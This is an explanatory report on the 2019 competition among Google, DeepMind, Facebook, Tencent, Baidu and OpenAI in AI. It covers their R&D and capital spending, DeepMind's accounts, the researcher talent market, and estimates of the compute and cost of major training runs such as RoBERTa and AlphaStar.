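# The competition among Google, Facebook, Tencent, Baidu and OpenAI in artificial intelligence in 2019

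## Who was competing in AI in 2019, and for what?

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory of about 100 people that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks a person can. In the Fortune report *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) called the money a "huge war chest" for competing with Google, Facebook and the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu.

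Google and Baidu ran search engines, Facebook and Tencent ran social networks and messaging services, and OpenAI had no commercial product. They competed in AI because each had a research lab working on much the same family of techniques.

### The labs

Google Brain, one of Google's two labs, belonged to the company's research division. In *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, Dean (2017) gave its mission as "Make machines intelligent. Improve people's lives." The team's work already ran inside Translate, Maps and other products with hundreds of millions of users. Its researchers could still set their own agendas, according to Google Research's *Google Brain Team's Mission*.

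DeepMind, the other Google lab, started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran it, spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep DeepMind a separate entity with access to Google's cash and computers, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. In 2019 it was a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It stayed separate from Google Brain until April 2023, when Hassabis (2023) told staff that the two labs would merge.

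Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, opened Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, said the company had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* By its fifth anniversary, FAIR had sites in eight cities, from Menlo Park to Tel Aviv. Facebook emphasized the lab's openness. It published papers early and gave away code, including PyTorch, a toolkit that many outside researchers adopted for building AI models.

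Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging service WeChat, started its AI Lab in April 2016 with the slogan "make AI everywhere", according to KrASIA's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab*. Tencent said in 2017 that more than 100 of its products used the lab's technology, and GeekWire put the company's AI staff at 70 researchers and 300 research engineers.

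Baidu went abroad earlier than its Chinese peers, opening an AI lab in Silicon Valley in 2014 and reportedly another there in 2017, according to Marketing-Interactive. Andrew Ng, a well-known researcher, helped build AI systems at both Google and Baidu (Vanian, 2019, *Why You Should Be Concerned About China's Gains in Artificial Intelligence*), so the two companies at times drew on the same people. Baidu was also strong in speech recognition. *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center written to raise the alarm about China, credits Baidu with a human-level speech system a year before Microsoft.

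OpenAI began in late 2015 as a nonprofit. Wealthy backers, most prominently Elon Musk, promised it $1 billion, and its founders presented it as a stand against corporate control of a powerful technology. By mid-2019 its researchers had built a team of five programs that beat some of the world's best players at the video game Dota 2, an unusually dexterous robot hand, and a program that could continue a sentence or two into a long, believable passage. In March 2019 it created a for-profit company to take outside investment.

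Microsoft was late to pursue AGI, though it already had a large and respected lab, Microsoft Research. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, cited that lab when Kahn sought reactions to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which had puzzled some observers. Microsoft provided cash and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through Azure, which rents out computing in Microsoft's data centres.

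Amazon mattered because it was the largest cloud provider, so a great deal of other people's AI ran on its machines. Alibaba held a similar position in China and had begun designing its own AI chips. Nvidia mattered because it made most of the chips the labs used to train their models.

### What they were building

All of these labs worked mainly with neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, also called parameters, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. To train the network, researchers show it examples, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this a great many times. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers.

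According to Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, the basic ideas of deep learning are decades old, but for most of that time computers could only apply them to toy problems. Results from ImageNet, an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, show how quickly that changed. An entry gets an image wrong if the right category is missing from its five best guesses. The winning error rate was 26% in 2011. In 2012 the only team using a neural network won with 16%, and by 2017 the winning rate was 2.3%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised for about 20 hours.

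Much of this came from hardware. Nearly all the work in a neural network is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that Nvidia and others developed for video games, can do thousands of these calculations at once. Google designed a chip specifically for this arithmetic, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Dean traces it to a rough calculation that, on ordinary processors, offering Google's improved speech recognition to all its users would have required doubling the number of computers in its data centres. The first TPU could only run models that had already been trained, and ran them 15 to 30 times as fast, on average, as the GPUs and ordinary processors of its day. Later versions could also train models.

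Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Google linked 1,024 of its third-generation TPUs into one machine with a peak speed of just over 100 petaflop/s, or 10^17 operations per second. A full day at that speed would come to about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, though real training runs reach only part of the peak.

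An OpenAI analysis that Dean reproduces found that the compute used to train a selection of important results had doubled every 3.43 months, which is about elevenfold growth a year. Dean compares this with the speed of ordinary processors, which experts by then expected to double only once in 20 years. Specialised chips were improving faster, but not nearly elevenfold a year, so most of the growth had to come from using more chips for longer. This expense is the main reason it made sense for a research lab to want a large reserve of money. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, told a conference in the same month as the Microsoft deal that labs would go on using more compute, but that growth of ten times a year was "just not possible", VentureBeat (2019) reported.

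Much of the best-known work of 2019 used one of two training methods. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and is rewarded for success. It suits games because the score is clear and a computer can play the same game millions of times. OpenAI used it to train its Dota 2 team, and DeepMind used it to train its programs for Go and StarCraft II.

A language model is a neural network that learns from text instead, by predicting missing or following words. Given "the capital of France is", a good one puts a high probability on "Paris". Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is the right answer, so a lab can use as much writing as it can collect and process. In pretraining, the lab trains the model this way on a large body of general text. It then adapts the model to a particular job, such as spotting abusive posts, with a much smaller set of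 labelled examples. FAIR's researchers had a broader hope for learning by prediction, mainly from images and video. Facebook suggested that a machine that learned to predict what came next might pick up "a form of common sense".

### Three prizes

The companies were competing for three things: research prestige, products and cloud customers, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Articles about the contest tended not to distinguish among them, though a company could be well ahead on one and hardly trying for another.

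Labs measured prestige by papers and awards. Around 500 Google employees co-authored more than 120 papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *Looking Back at 2019, and Forward to 2020 and Beyond* (Dean, 2020). Facebook listed best-paper awards from four conferences in a single year, and Tencent's lab had passed 100 publications. This prestige probably helped most with hiring. Publishing was a poor way to hold a lead, though, because it made a lab's methods available to every rival.

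The returns on AI came from products. Google put BERT, its pretrained language model, into its search engine in 2019, and Dean called the result the biggest improvement in search quality in five years. Facebook used a similar model, RoBERTa, to screen posts for hate speech and bullying. It had more than two billion users and could not afford to have people do the job. Almost all the aims in Tencent's *Artificial Intelligence* are product improvements: better recommendations, livelier social features and better games.

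The competition over products included competition for cloud customers. A provider whose data centres can handle the largest AI projects can sell that capacity to others, and Microsoft (2019) said that its partnership with OpenAI would extend Azure's abilities in "large-scale AI systems". Facebook did not rent out computing, so it could not compete for these customers.

OpenAI and DeepMind both said their goal was AGI. OpenAI (2019) defined it more demandingly than usual, as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. It said that building a product was the obvious way to pay for the work but would change its focus, so it planned to license some technology through Microsoft instead. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) described DeepMind's mission as "understanding and recreating intelligence itself",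 but its staff also spent part of 2019 working on app recommendations for Google's Play Store and on raising the value of Google's wind energy.

Facebook's position was less settled. Yann LeCun, the deep-learning pioneer who set up FAIR, gave the lab the goal of human-like intelligence, and Facebook (2019) still listed human-level systems among the lab's founding goals. A year later Pesenti, by then in charge of both research and applied AI, told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI." He objected partly to the term, which treats human intelligence as a single general-purpose thing. Schroepfer judged the lab by its effect on Facebook's products, but was more patient with it than with a product team.

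The companies paying for AGI research had reasons that did not depend on achieving it. Fortune (2020) concluded from the Microsoft deal that side benefits, such as improved algorithms and better cloud computing, mattered as much as AGI itself, and Fortune (2021) described AGI as a moonshot whose goal was somewhat beside the point. That seems right for Microsoft and Alphabet in 2019, so a lab's stated aim is weak evidence of what its backer was paying for.

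### The "seven giants"

Many readers at the time would have met a simpler account of the contest, in which a few very large companies in two countries would settle it. The best-known version came from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google in China, whose book *AI Superpowers* appeared in September 2018. Xing (2018) reported in *A tale of two tech giants*, for the state newspaper China Daily, that Lee told audiences only seven companies could produce another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning. Four were American (Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) and three were Chinese (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent).

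Lee, however, put the odds of an American company making such a breakthrough at under 10%. As Chandler (2018) explains in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, the book's argument starts from the premise that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers are enough and the advantage goes to whoever has the most data. China had more than 800 million internet users, who did more of their daily business by phone than Americans did and so left a richer record. Lee therefore expected China to be slightly ahead in AI products within five years, or by about 2023. In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, Lee (2018) wrote that there was no known engineering path to general AI and that it would take dozens of big breakthroughs, when the field had seen one in 60 years.

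Other writers kept the same list of companies but not all of the argument. The Belfer Center essay uses the phrase "Seven Giants of the AI age" and calls China a full peer of the United States in applying AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Battle for Artificial Intelligence Supremacy* narrows the field to Amazon and Alibaba, because they knew what people actually bought, and expects Alibaba to win. In *The Big Nine*, Amy Webb (2019), a futurist at New York University, adds IBM and Apple to the seven. She worries less about which company wins than about whose interests the winners serve. In her view, the American companies serve the market's interests and the Chinese companies serve their government's.

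OpenAI is on neither list. That omission is reasonable if data decides the competition, since a lab with no product has no users to collect data from. The Belfer Center essay concedes that the United States would gain the advantage if the next decade depended on breakthroughs, but it also holds that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power". OpenAI was betting heavily on computing power, and in July 2019 it got the money to do so from Microsoft, one of Lee's seven giants. The following sections test the claim that the giants would decide the outcome, starting with what each lab could spend and whom it could hire.

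## How much did the labs spend, and whom did they employ?

Microsoft's $1 billion was a large sum for OpenAI, a laboratory of about 100 people, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent that much on research and development (R&D) every two weeks in 2019. The table covers the four companies that Fortune named as OpenAI's rivals. Its figures come from the year-end results of Alphabet (2020), Facebook (2020) and Baidu (2020), and from Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2019* (2020). The two Chinese companies report in renminbi (RMB), which the table converts at 6.9081 to the dollar, the 2019 average in the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2021).

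| Company | Revenue ($bn) | R&D ($bn) | R&D as share of revenue | Capital spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 161.9 | 26.0 | 16% | 23.5 |
| Facebook | 70.7 | 13.6 | 19% | 15.1 |
| Tencent | 54.6 | 4.4 | 8% | 4.7 |
| Baidu | 15.5 | 2.7 | 17% | 0.9 |

Capital spending is money for things that last for years, such as land, buildings and servers. The companies count it slightly differently, but not enough to change the comparison much. Alphabet and Facebook report the cash they paid during the year, while Tencent reports the value of what it added, whether or not it had paid for it yet. Facebook's figure rises to $15.65 billion if it includes payments on leased equipment.

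In 2019, Alphabet and Facebook together spent five to six times as much on R&D as Tencent and Baidu combined, and about seven times as much on buildings and machines. Tencent had three quarters of Facebook's revenue but spent only a third as much on R&D. Baidu put a slightly larger share of its revenue into R&D than Alphabet did, but it was a much smaller company. Baidu's operating income fell by 59% that year, and it cut capital spending by 27%. Tencent increased its capital spending by 35% and spent more than half of the year's total in the last three months.

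Converting spending into dollars probably makes the Chinese companies look weaker than they were. About 80% of Tencent's R&D spending went on staff, and engineers cost less in Shenzhen than in California, so each dollar bought more work, though not more Nvidia chips.

### Why these totals are only a ceiling

None of the four companies reported how much of its R&D money went to AI. Alphabet's $26.0 billion paid for engineers working on Android, YouTube and self-driving cars as well as for Google Brain and DeepMind. Tencent discussed R&D mainly in connection with its game studios. iQIYI, Baidu's video-streaming business, accounted for about 15% of Baidu's total. A quarter of Facebook's R&D spending was employee pay in shares, which costs shareholders but uses no cash.

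Capital spending is an even rougher guide to spending on AI. It includes offices, and the data centres that trained neural networks also stored photographs, served videos and ran search engines. Adding the two columns would count some money twice, because a company records a server as capital spending on purchase, then charges the cost to its expenses, partly under R&D, over the years it uses the machine.

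The totals are therefore an upper limit on what each company spent on in-house AI research, and the true figure was probably far lower. They exclude acquisitions, such as Google's purchase of DeepMind.

At the end of 2019, Alphabet held $119.7 billion in cash and securities and Facebook held $54.9 billion. Tencent held about $29.5 billion in cash and deposits, though it owed slightly more than that, and Baidu held $21.2 billion. Even Baidu could have matched Microsoft's investment in OpenAI many times over. Managers' views of what larger AI projects were worth held these companies back in 2019 more than a shortage of money did.

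### DeepMind's accounts

Google Brain and Facebook AI Research were parts of larger companies and published no accounts. DeepMind was a separate British company, so it had to file accounts each year with Companies House, the public registry. *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (Lanxon, 2019) reported the figures for 2017 and 2018, and *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reported those for 2019. The Standard gave the staff costs for the last two of those years.

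| £ million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 54.4 | 102.8 | 265.5 |
| Loss | 302.2 | 470.2 | 476.6 |
| Revenue plus loss | 356.6 | 573.0 | 742.1 |
| Staff and related costs | about 200 | 398 | 468 |

Adding DeepMind's loss to its revenue gives a rough total for what the lab cost to run, though tax and interest make the figure slightly inexact. On this measure, its costs doubled in two years to about £740 million. That is roughly $950 million at the year's average exchange rate, or a little under 4% of Alphabet's R&D spending.

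The loss is a poor measure of the lab's growth. Total costs rose by about 30% in 2019, but the loss rose by only 1.4% because revenue rose by 158%. News reports gave the loss in dollars, as $572 million for 2018 and $649 million for 2019. Nearly all of that 13% increase came from the pound being stronger when reporters converted the second figure.

DeepMind's costs rose by about £169 million in 2019, and staff accounted for £70 million of the increase. The filing, quoted in AIwire's *DeepMind, Google’s AI Unit, Reports Big Loss*, attributes the rise mainly to "technical infrastructure, staff costs and other related charges". Staff spending grew by 18% and all other spending by more than half, but staff still made up a little over 60% of total costs.

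Nearly all of DeepMind's revenue must have come from its owner. AIwire found it unclear from the filing whether the lab had done its paid research for Alphabet's customers or for Google's own projects. But DeepMind sold nothing to the public, and the applied work it talked about was for Google: app recommendations, travel times in Maps, and energy use in data centres. One part of Alphabet was therefore paying another at a price Alphabet could set. If Google had paid more for the same work, DeepMind would have reported a smaller loss, so the bottom line meant little. In 2020, DeepMind's revenue tripled to about £826 million and it reported its first profit, about £44 million, though it still had no product of its own on the market.

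Most of the DeepMind debt that made headlines in 2019 was also owed to its owner, Alphabet, which had lent £883 million of the £1.04 billion due within the year. During 2019 Google's Irish holding company waived repayment of £1.1 billion in loans and interest. In effect, Alphabet had lent the lab money to cover its losses and then forgave the loans.

The accounts are least informative about computing. AIwire puts DeepMind's 2019 spending on construction and equipment at about $1.75 million. That would not have bought the large numbers of TPUs on which DeepMind trained its programs, so the machines must have belonged to Google. DeepMind did pay something for "technical infrastructure", but an outsider cannot tell how many chips that covered or whether Google charged what another customer would have paid. The accounts also leave out the Google engineers who designed the TPU and kept the data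 centres running. DeepMind's real cost to Alphabet could easily have been well above £740 million. OpenAI had no parent company to supply chips, data centres or engineers.

### Was the money well spent?

DeepMind's loss for 2018 prompted a public argument. In August 2019, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued against the company's strategy in a Wired article, *DeepMind's Losses and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He did not think the sum was outrageous, noting that physicists had spent more on the Large Hadron Collider and arguing that a machine with general intelligence would be worth far more than DeepMind had cost.

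Marcus objected that DeepMind had staked too much on deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, because what they learned did not carry over to even slightly different situations. A program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout could fail if someone moved the paddle up by a few pixels. DeepMind's StarCraft II program had beaten professionals on a single map, playing one of the game's three races. Marcus argued that if each small change meant training again, the method was a long way from general intelligence and would be hard to turn into products. He also worried about how the rest of the field would fare if investors lost patience.

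This worry had little financial basis. DeepMind cost Alphabet a few percent of its R&D budget, and Alphabet had enough cash to fund the lab at that rate for more than a century. Even a modest chance of an important result could justify the expense, as could keeping those researchers away from competitors.

The scientific part of Marcus's criticism was stronger, and later events partly supported it and partly weakened it. Within three months DeepMind had a StarCraft program that played all three races at the game's highest rank, although it had trained separate players for each race. In November 2020 its AlphaFold system won an international contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and the company told reporters that it had laid the foundations in 2019, the year of the £476.6 million loss. AlphaFold showed that the lab was producing more than game players, but it did less to answer Marcus's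 point about method, because it learned from protein structures that biologists had already worked out, and not by trial and error. Reinforcement learning later became a standard way of improving large language models, but those models had first learned a great deal from text.

### The market for researchers

DeepMind's staff and related costs for 2019 come to nearly £470,000 per employee, based on its headcount of about 1,000 in late 2020. This includes more than salary, and the true figure was probably higher because the headcount was still growing. DeepMind's best-known researchers could ask for more than $1 million a year, according to The Standard, because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted them. Even as a nonprofit, OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its public tax filings.

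*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) offers an explanation for these prices. Researchers did not understand well why deep learning worked, so much of the skill came from experience and was not yet in textbooks. A lab could read a rival's paper and still struggle to reproduce the result. Hiring someone who had done similar work was often the quickest way to learn how. Large technology firms also bought dozens of start-ups, primarily for their staff.

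Large firms also recruited 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count by the finance researchers Gofman and Jin that Ahmed and Wahed cite. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, found that 65% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2019, up from 44% in 2010. Pay at the very top has since risen far above 2019 levels. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

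The best evidence on where these people came from is a study by MacroPolo, a think tank that was part of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo took a random sample of 175 papers, with 675 authors, from those accepted by the 2019 NeurIPS conference, and looked up where each author had studied and was working. The conference accepted about a fifth of submissions, so MacroPolo treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20% of the field. It used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for their country of origin. In 2024 it published a second edition, covering NeurIPS 2022.

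| Share of NeurIPS authors | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2019 | 20% | 29% |
| Workplace, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| First degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Workplace, 2022 | 42% | 28% |

By 2019, China had educated more of these researchers than any other country, but most of them worked elsewhere, largely in the United States. Nearly nine in ten of those who went from a Chinese university to an American graduate school stayed in the United States to work. A sample of 675 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, perhaps slightly more because co-authors tend to come from the same place, but the gaps in 2019 are far larger than that.

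MacroPolo's study covered only authors at one conference, NeurIPS. They publish new methods, so the study provides little information about the engineers who turn methods into products. Kai-Fu Lee's forecast for China relied partly on those engineers. But MacroPolo measured roughly the right group for labs trying to build something new, and in 2019 American employers had more than five times as many of these researchers as Chinese employers.

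By 2022 that ratio had fallen to 1.5. This seems to be more because new researchers stayed in China than because established ones returned. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed up on 100 Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who had been working at American institutions, and found that 87 still were.

### Departures from Baidu and Tencent

Baidu and Tencent also had trouble keeping the people they put in charge of AI. Andrew Ng joined Baidu as chief scientist in 2014 and left in March 2017, when its AI group had about 1,300 people. Qi Lu, a former senior executive at Microsoft, had become Baidu's chief operating officer in January 2017 to lead its turn towards AI. In May 2018 Baidu announced that he would step down for personal and family reasons, and its shares fell by about a tenth. Zhang Tong, a machine-learning researcher who had worked at Baidu, took over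 Tencent's AI Lab in 2017. He left around the end of 2018 and returned to academia at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

So both companies went into 2019 without their best-known AI leaders. American companies lost leaders too: John Giannandrea, who ran search and AI at Google, moved to Apple in April 2018. Some of the researchers under Ng and Lu stayed at Baidu, and in December 2019 a Baidu language model became the first to score above 90 on GLUE, the main English language-understanding benchmark of the time. The departures probably hurt recruitment abroad more than research, because having a famous lab head mattered a good deal to recruits there.

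### Firms and universities

The firms' spending also changed who could do AI research. Ahmed and Wahed tried to measure this change using 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing.

Firms published more AI papers after deep learning took off, but they might have done so anyway, so the researchers estimated what would have happened without it. They chose 2012 as the turning point because a neural network's win in that year's ImageNet contest had surprised most of the field. For each AI conference, they combined non-AI conferences into a weighted mixture that had followed a similar path before 2012. They estimated the effect of deep learning as the difference between the real conference and this mixture after 2012.

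One study found that 46 of the world's largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than expected. This is a large effect, since those companies averaged only 23 papers a year per conference across the whole dataset. The top 50 universities also published 40 more than expected, while universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked between 301 and 500 published five fewer.

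A paper counts for a group if at least one of its authors belongs to that group. A joint paper from Google and Stanford therefore counts for both the firms and the elite universities, and some of the same papers contribute to both groups' gains. "Fewer" means fewer than estimated for a world without deep learning. AI conferences grew quickly in these years, so a lower-ranked university could have published more papers than before and still count as having lost ground.

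Ahmed and Wahed call the cause a "compute divide", in which only rich institutions had the chips. Their evidence for this step is weaker. It comes from the words in the papers, which suggest that large firms concentrated on deep learning more than universities did. But the firms also had private data and the money to hire, as Ahmed and Wahed say. The comparison of conferences gives good reason to think that deep learning favoured large firms and elite universities, but it cannot separate the effect of the chips from that of their other advantages.

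In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined who trained the largest models. From a dataset of about 650 notable models, they selected those in the top quarter for training compute among models of the same period. University labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams made 81%. At NeurIPS 2021, papers with an author from industry reported hardware five times as powerful, on average, as that in papers without one.

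Money is the main reason they give, but not the only one. Running hundreds of chips as a single machine takes specialised engineering, and a PhD student working alone or in a small team is unlikely to have the training or time for it. Academics also have less reason to want such machines, since a small improvement on a well-studied problem may be very valuable to a company but of little interest to journals.

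Many university researchers adapted by studying models that companies had released. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers about Google's BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Studying these models gave academics an affordable way to take part in language-model research, but firms still chose which models to build and release. Industry's dominance has continued, with firms producing nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, which counts models of every size.

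China was a partial exception. Chinese research organisations built a notable fraction of the large models that came from outside industry, and Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the divide may be narrower in China. They point to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-sponsored lab that gave researchers an unusual amount of money and computing power to train large models. However, they give no figure for the Chinese share, and the exception mostly concerns the years after 2019. BAAI opened in late 2018 and announced its best-known large model, Wu Dao 2.0, in 2021.

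## What did the largest training runs cost, and how did owning data centres help?

In 2019 a large training run cost a company very little if it already owned the machines, but the machines were expensive. Facebook trained its language model RoBERTa, published that July, on 1,024 Nvidia GPUs. With their servers and network, those GPUs would have cost about $24 million to buy, and the training used up roughly $80,000 of their value. A well-funded university group could have afforded $80,000 but not $24 million.

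Labs often published a model's size and the hardware they used to train it, but rarely what the training cost. Researchers comparing runs therefore start by estimating training compute.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, sets out two methods. One counts the operations. For a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

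A token is a word or a piece of a word, and it is counted again each time the model trains on it. To make a prediction, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

The other method starts from the hardware:

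training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%.

*RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) gives enough detail to try both. The model has 355 million parameters and trained for 500,000 steps, each on about 8,000 sequences of 512 tokens. That makes about 2.05 trillion tokens, so the count is 6 × (3.55 × 10^8) × (2.05 × 10^12), or about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

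The hardware method starts with the GPU, Nvidia's V100, which had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 of them for "approximately one day" to train for 100,000 steps, so the full 500,000 steps would have taken about five days, or 432,000 seconds. At 30% utilisation, this gives 1,024 × 432,000 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3, or about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly four times the count.

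Epoch AI lists RoBERTa at 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is almost exactly the geometric mean of the two results and was probably calculated that way. The results differ because of utilisation, and they match only if the GPUs ran at about 8% of their peak speed, far below the usual range. That is believable for 2019, when few teams had experience of running a thousand GPUs as one machine. Taking "one day" to mean the whole run makes the disagreement easy to miss, because it gives 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP and seems to confirm the count.

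The count is probably more accurate because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation, and Epoch AI prefers counting in its guide for the same reason. If so, the listed figure is about twice as high as it should be. An error of that size is normal for this kind of work, since even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

Estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, differ much more. In the discussion under alexlyzhov's 2021 forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, they range from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a forty-fold difference. The highest estimate assumes that 600 versions of the program each trained on 16 TPUs for a full 14 days. alexlyzhov replied that DeepMind had added the versions one after another, and that older ones mostly served as fixed opponents. DeepMind's later paper described 12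 programs training on 32 TPUs each for 44 days, from which alexlyzhov calculated 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Another reader pointed out that this calculation gave each chip the speed of a whole four-chip TPU board. Correcting the mistake gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

### The large runs of 2019

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and its chip counts for every run except ERNIE 2.0. The table includes the main rivals' best-known runs and a few others of similar size.

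| Lab | Run | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | AlphaStar | 384 TPUs | 1.1 × 10^23 | about $12 million, by one doubtful estimate |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 1,536 GPUs | 6.7 × 10^22 | no estimate |
| Google | T5, largest version | 512 TPUs | 3.3 × 10^22 | about $10 million for the whole project |
| Google and Carnegie Mellon | Noisy Student (images) | 1,024 TPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 | no estimate |
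| Nvidia | Megatron-BERT | 512 GPUs | 2.2 × 10^22 | no estimate |
| Facebook | XLM-RoBERTa | 500 GPUs | 2.1 × 10^22 | no estimate |
| Facebook | RoBERTa | 1,024 GPUs | 8.5 × 10^21 | about $80,000 of wear on the hardware |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | unknown | 1.9 × 10^21 | no estimate |
| Baidu | ERNIE 2.0, larger version | 64 GPUs | no estimate | no estimate |

The two largest runs trained programs to play video games. GPT-2, which attracted more public attention than any other language model that year, used less than 3% as much compute as OpenAI's Dota 2 program. Baidu trained ERNIE 2.0 on a sixteenth as many GPUs as Facebook used for RoBERTa. A closer comparison is difficult because there are few compute estimates for Baidu's models. Epoch AI estimates that ERNIE-GEN, a Baidu language model from August 2020, used 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about a fortieth as much as RoBERTa.

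The costs in the last column measure different things. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) gives the $10 million figure for T5, a Google language model. It is a guess at what the whole project, including many smaller experiments, would have cost at Google's public rental prices. The $12 million for AlphaStar seems too high for the hardware it used. Its final run used 384 chips for 44 days, or about 405,000 chip-hours, so $12 million would mean paying about $30 per chip-hour. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the rental cost for a 2022 model, which used a newer and faster chip, at about $1.70 per chip-hour. At that price AlphaStar's final run would have cost about $700,000. Experiments and the ordinary processors that ran the StarCraft games would add to this, but probably not enough to reach $12 million.

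Experiments are a large part of any project's cost. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with 2.2 as the middle value. For GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, they estimate the hardware cost of the whole development at about $4 million. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of the total cost in the four projects they studied closely.

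Even $12 million would have been little more than 1% of what DeepMind cost to run in 2019, so the big labs could have afforded much larger runs than they attempted.

### How fast was training compute growing?

The figure Dean reproduced, one doubling every 3.4 months, comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which covered 15 well-known results. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, needed only two graphics cards. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from October 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself, used 300,000 times as much compute, or about 18 doublings in 61 months.

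*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found slower growth in a study of 123 models. The compute used to train ordinary models doubled every 5.7 months between 2010 and 2022. For a small group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015, it doubled about every 10 months.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for the years that OpenAI covered, close to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's single trend line began with cheap academic projects and ended with the most expensive work of a very rich company. It therefore combined steady growth with a jump in budgets that companies could not repeat once they were already spending heavily. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident about the split between large and ordinary models, which they made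 partly by eye.

The OpenAI trend also depended on uncertain figures. In 2021 alexlyzhov put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly in line with OpenAI's estimate, but Epoch AI's database now lists 6.5 × 10^20, about 300 times less. One possible reason is that such a program uses compute both to play practice games and to learn from them, and counting only the learning gives a much smaller total. With the lower figure, the doubling time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero rises from 3.4 months to 5.8, but measuring from AlexNet to Google's 2016 translation system still gives about 3.5 months. The result depends heavily on the choice of end point because there were so few very large models.

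alexlyzhov found that the largest training run had less than doubled in size in the three years after OpenAI's analysis, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before it. Staying on the trend would have required a run 100 times the size of GPT-3 by 2021, which would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

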